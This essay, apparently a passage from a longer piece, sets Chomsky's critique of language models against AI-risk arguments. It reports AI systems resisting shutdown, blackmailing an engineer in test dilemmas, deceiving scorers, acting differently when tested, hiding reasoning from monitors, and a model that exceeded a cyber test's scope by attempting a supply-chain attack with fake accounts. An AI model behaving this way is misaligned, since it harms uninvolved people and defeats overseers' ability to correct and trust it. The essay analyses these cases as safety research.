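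Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell define the danger by what a system achieves, which avoids the question of whether it has a humanlike mind. Bostrom counts a system as superintelligent if it greatly outperforms people in almost every field, however it works inside. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. He imagines a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. It needs neither a built-in wish to survive nor a person's understanding of what "coffee" means.

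Russell's example assumes that the robot has an objective and pursues it consistently, which is not obviously true of a network trained to continue text. The assumption is more plausible for systems that developers have also trained by reward, though even those may learn a loose collection of habits instead of a single aim. Sceptics can reasonably raise this objection, but it is unrelated to grammar.

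Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI systems already cause. Bender also argues that people who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction, such as Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". Her examples of technology sold as AI include systems that purport to tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. These systems do not work, and their errors can ruin a person's life.

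Bender and Hanna are right that harms of this kind do not depend on future progress. But present harms are not evidence that a later danger is small, and talk of extinction is a distraction only if that danger is small or nobody can do anything about it. Arguing that the danger is small because language models do not understand what they write would again require premise 2.

### The warnings of November 2026

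Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, thinks language models do understand, and he expects AI to become more intelligent than people, who may then be unable to control it. In an earlier interview, the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said that people might manage to keep such systems benevolent, "But maybe not." He pointed out that far more people were working on making AI better than on preventing it from getting out of control.

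Hinton was more worried by November 2026, when he hosted a series of public lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He compared a person supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

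The comparison with nature is weaker evidence than it seems, because no animal has ever designed and trained a more intelligent one. Developers choose what an AI system learns from and what it is rewarded for, but this helps only if they can tell what the training has produced. Hinton told the audience that a system can learn to give answers people like without pursuing the goals its makers intended.

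Hinton and Chomsky disagree sharply about what goes on inside a language model, but that disagreement does not settle how dangerous one could be. Someone who thinks language models understand nothing can replace "more intelligent" in Hinton's warning with "better at getting results", and the problem of control remains.

Paul Christiano, who gave the lectures, helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after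 such a takeover.

He called the risk "something like a coin flip" over three years if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow development down. Constantin (2026) reports his estimate for the coming year as about 10 per cent in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If both figures assume the same pace of development, most of the risk falls after the first year. A 10 per cent risk in the first year would need to be followed by about 25 per cent in each of the next two, which gives a 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5 chance of avoiding a takeover over the three years.

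These numbers are one expert's judgment, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. The mechanism Christiano describes is easier to assess. Training rewards a system for a high score, and a system can sometimes get one by deceiving whoever does the scoring. In a later lecture, he described how such a system might also resist control. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his example of a government that tries to shut down AI while the system recruits human allies and sets people with conflicting goals against one another. The public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

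A system that did this would need to use language well enough to persuade people, but need not have learned it as a child does.

### Tay, Mars and moral principles

The 2023 essay's argument about morality bears more directly on control than its argument about syntax does. Chomsky and his colleagues hold that a truly intelligent mind limits its own creativity with ethical principles, and criticises those principles too. In their view, ChatGPT has no such principles, so its developers can only loosen or tighten its restrictions. It must be free to write new things to be useful, but most users will reject it if it writes offensive things. The essay cites Microsoft's Tay as an example of too little restriction and ChatGPT's refusal to take a position on Mars as an example of too much. It concludes that developers "will continue to struggle" to find a balance.

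Later in the exchange about Mars, Watumull asked ChatGPT whether its moral indifference was immoral. ChatGPT answered that it had no moral beliefs, and that the people who design, train and use AI are responsible for keeping it in line with their principles. Chomsky and colleagues compare this answer to "the banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and to the excuse of following orders.

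The comparison with Eichmann is unfair because he was a person who could have acted on moral beliefs. If ChatGPT has none, as the essay maintains, its answer was accurate. Many people who want stricter control of AI would also agree with what ChatGPT wrote about responsibility.

The forecast that developers would keep struggling has held up much better, but the essay's explanation for the struggle is only partly right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested whether moral reasoning in the training text affects how models behave. The study built on a finding from the year before that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

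They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas: a chance to blackmail someone, a chance to sabotage research, and a chance to frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
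| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped only a little, which supports the essay's complaint about crude restrictions. Adding reasons helped far more. Training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice worked as well as the larger set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Claude wrote and revised this training material itself, so a language model produced moral reasoning good enough to improve a language model's conduct.

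Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the misbehaviour came partly from science fiction. When training has not prepared a model for a situation, it may treat the situation as the start of a dramatic story and act as AIs do in such stories. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Bender worries about how science fiction affects the public's idea of AI, but science fiction may also have affected the model's behaviour.

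These results contradict the claim that chatbots are "constitutionally unable" to balance creativity with constraint, at least as a claim about behaviour. They do not show that the model reasons from principles before it acts. The training examples gave reasons as explanations to a user, and a model could learn to write such explanations and to behave better without the reasons causing the behaviour.

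### Rules that fit the same examples

The training also did not always carry over to new situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on dilemmas like those in the test, test scores improved but results on separate audits did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training meant to shape a model's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

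As with simple yes/no questions in English, the training examples fit more than one rule. A thousand examples of an AI declining to blackmail someone are compatible with each of these:

- Do not harm people to reach a goal.
- Do not blackmail people.
- Do not misbehave in anything that looks like a test.

All three rules score perfectly in training and differ only in cases the training left out. The rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias. Children reliably learn the right rule for forming questions, whatever the reason. No known bias reliably leads a network to the first rule on the list, and the results with ethical reasons suggest that developers can encourage a network to learn that rule but can't guarantee that it will.

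Chomsky has argued for decades that examples alone do not determine what a learner concludes from them. This is an argument for innate knowledge of grammar. It is also a reason for concern about AI training, because a developer can supply excellent examples and still get a system that has learned the wrong lesson.

### A model that called an act harmful and did it anyway

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, November 2025) is a public adaptation of a document written for Anthropic's staff. It describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", meaning roughly that they act as people intend, and explains why evhub was still very worried about future ones. An incident in the summer of 2026 showed that there was reason to worry.

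In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could break into computers. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

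The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the evaluation in simulations to find out why this had happened. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were only part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

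The model's guess that nobody was real was correct in the replays, which were simulations, even if its reasons were bad, but the same kind of guess was wrong in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that it believes the situation is simulated.

Chomsky and colleagues could fairly say that the incident supports them. They accused chatbots of endorsing "ethical and unethical decisions alike", and here a model gave the right answer to a moral question and then did the wrong thing. This resembles the gap between competence and performance. When a speaker knows a rule but sometimes breaks it, a linguist can study the knowledge and treat the mistakes as noise. Someone responsible for safety has to focus on the mistakes, because a system's moral knowledge protects nobody if the system does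 not act on it.

But the incident also undermines any reassurance in the essay, because a system can become more intelligent without its goals becoming any closer to ours. Chomsky and colleagues described ChatGPT's answers as "moral indifference born of unintelligence", as if the moral failing and the lack of ability came from the same source. Mythos 5 was capable enough to plan an attack through other people's software and invent supporters for it. Hinton said in Toronto that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things, and Bostrom had argued in 2014 that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal.

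### Why a system without insight is hard to vouch for

Chomsky's oldest complaint, that a statistical model can predict well without giving any insight, is the part of his critique that most supports concern about AI risk. Someone who has to declare an AI system safe needs to know what it would do in untested conditions, for instance if it controlled a company's computers and believed nobody was watching. Any prediction of this kind is a counterfactual claim, like the claim that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. Chomsky and colleagues were right that an explanation supports such claims and a record of past behaviour does not.

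Testing provides a record of past behaviour. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At a rate of 1 per cent, a system that carries out a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

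Even this calculation depends on the tests resembling ordinary use. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they believe the tester wants. If so, more tests of the same kind will not help much, just as more films of falling leaves would not help predict how a hammer falls on the Moon.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Hinton told Mounk that these models think by predicting words, looking at what they have written and predicting more, and that this is "why we can see them thinking". But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads a model's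 stated reasons may also accept invalid justifications like those in the AISI replays.

The remaining option is to look inside the network. For years, Lindsey's team at Anthropic mainly aimed to understand such networks fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. Over the past year, the team has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It looks for signs of misconduct in a model's internal activity and investigates the causes of particular incidents. This work could catch a dangerous system before it does harm, and because networks are much easier to examine than brains, researchers may eventually understand them. But knowing why one model misbehaved is not enough to predict how its successor will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

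People trust others whose minds they cannot explain. Airline passengers do not know how a pilot's brain works, but they can rely on decades of flights, and they know that the pilot also wants to land safely. A new AI model has a short record, and its developers cannot yet establish what it would try to do outside the conditions it was trained in.
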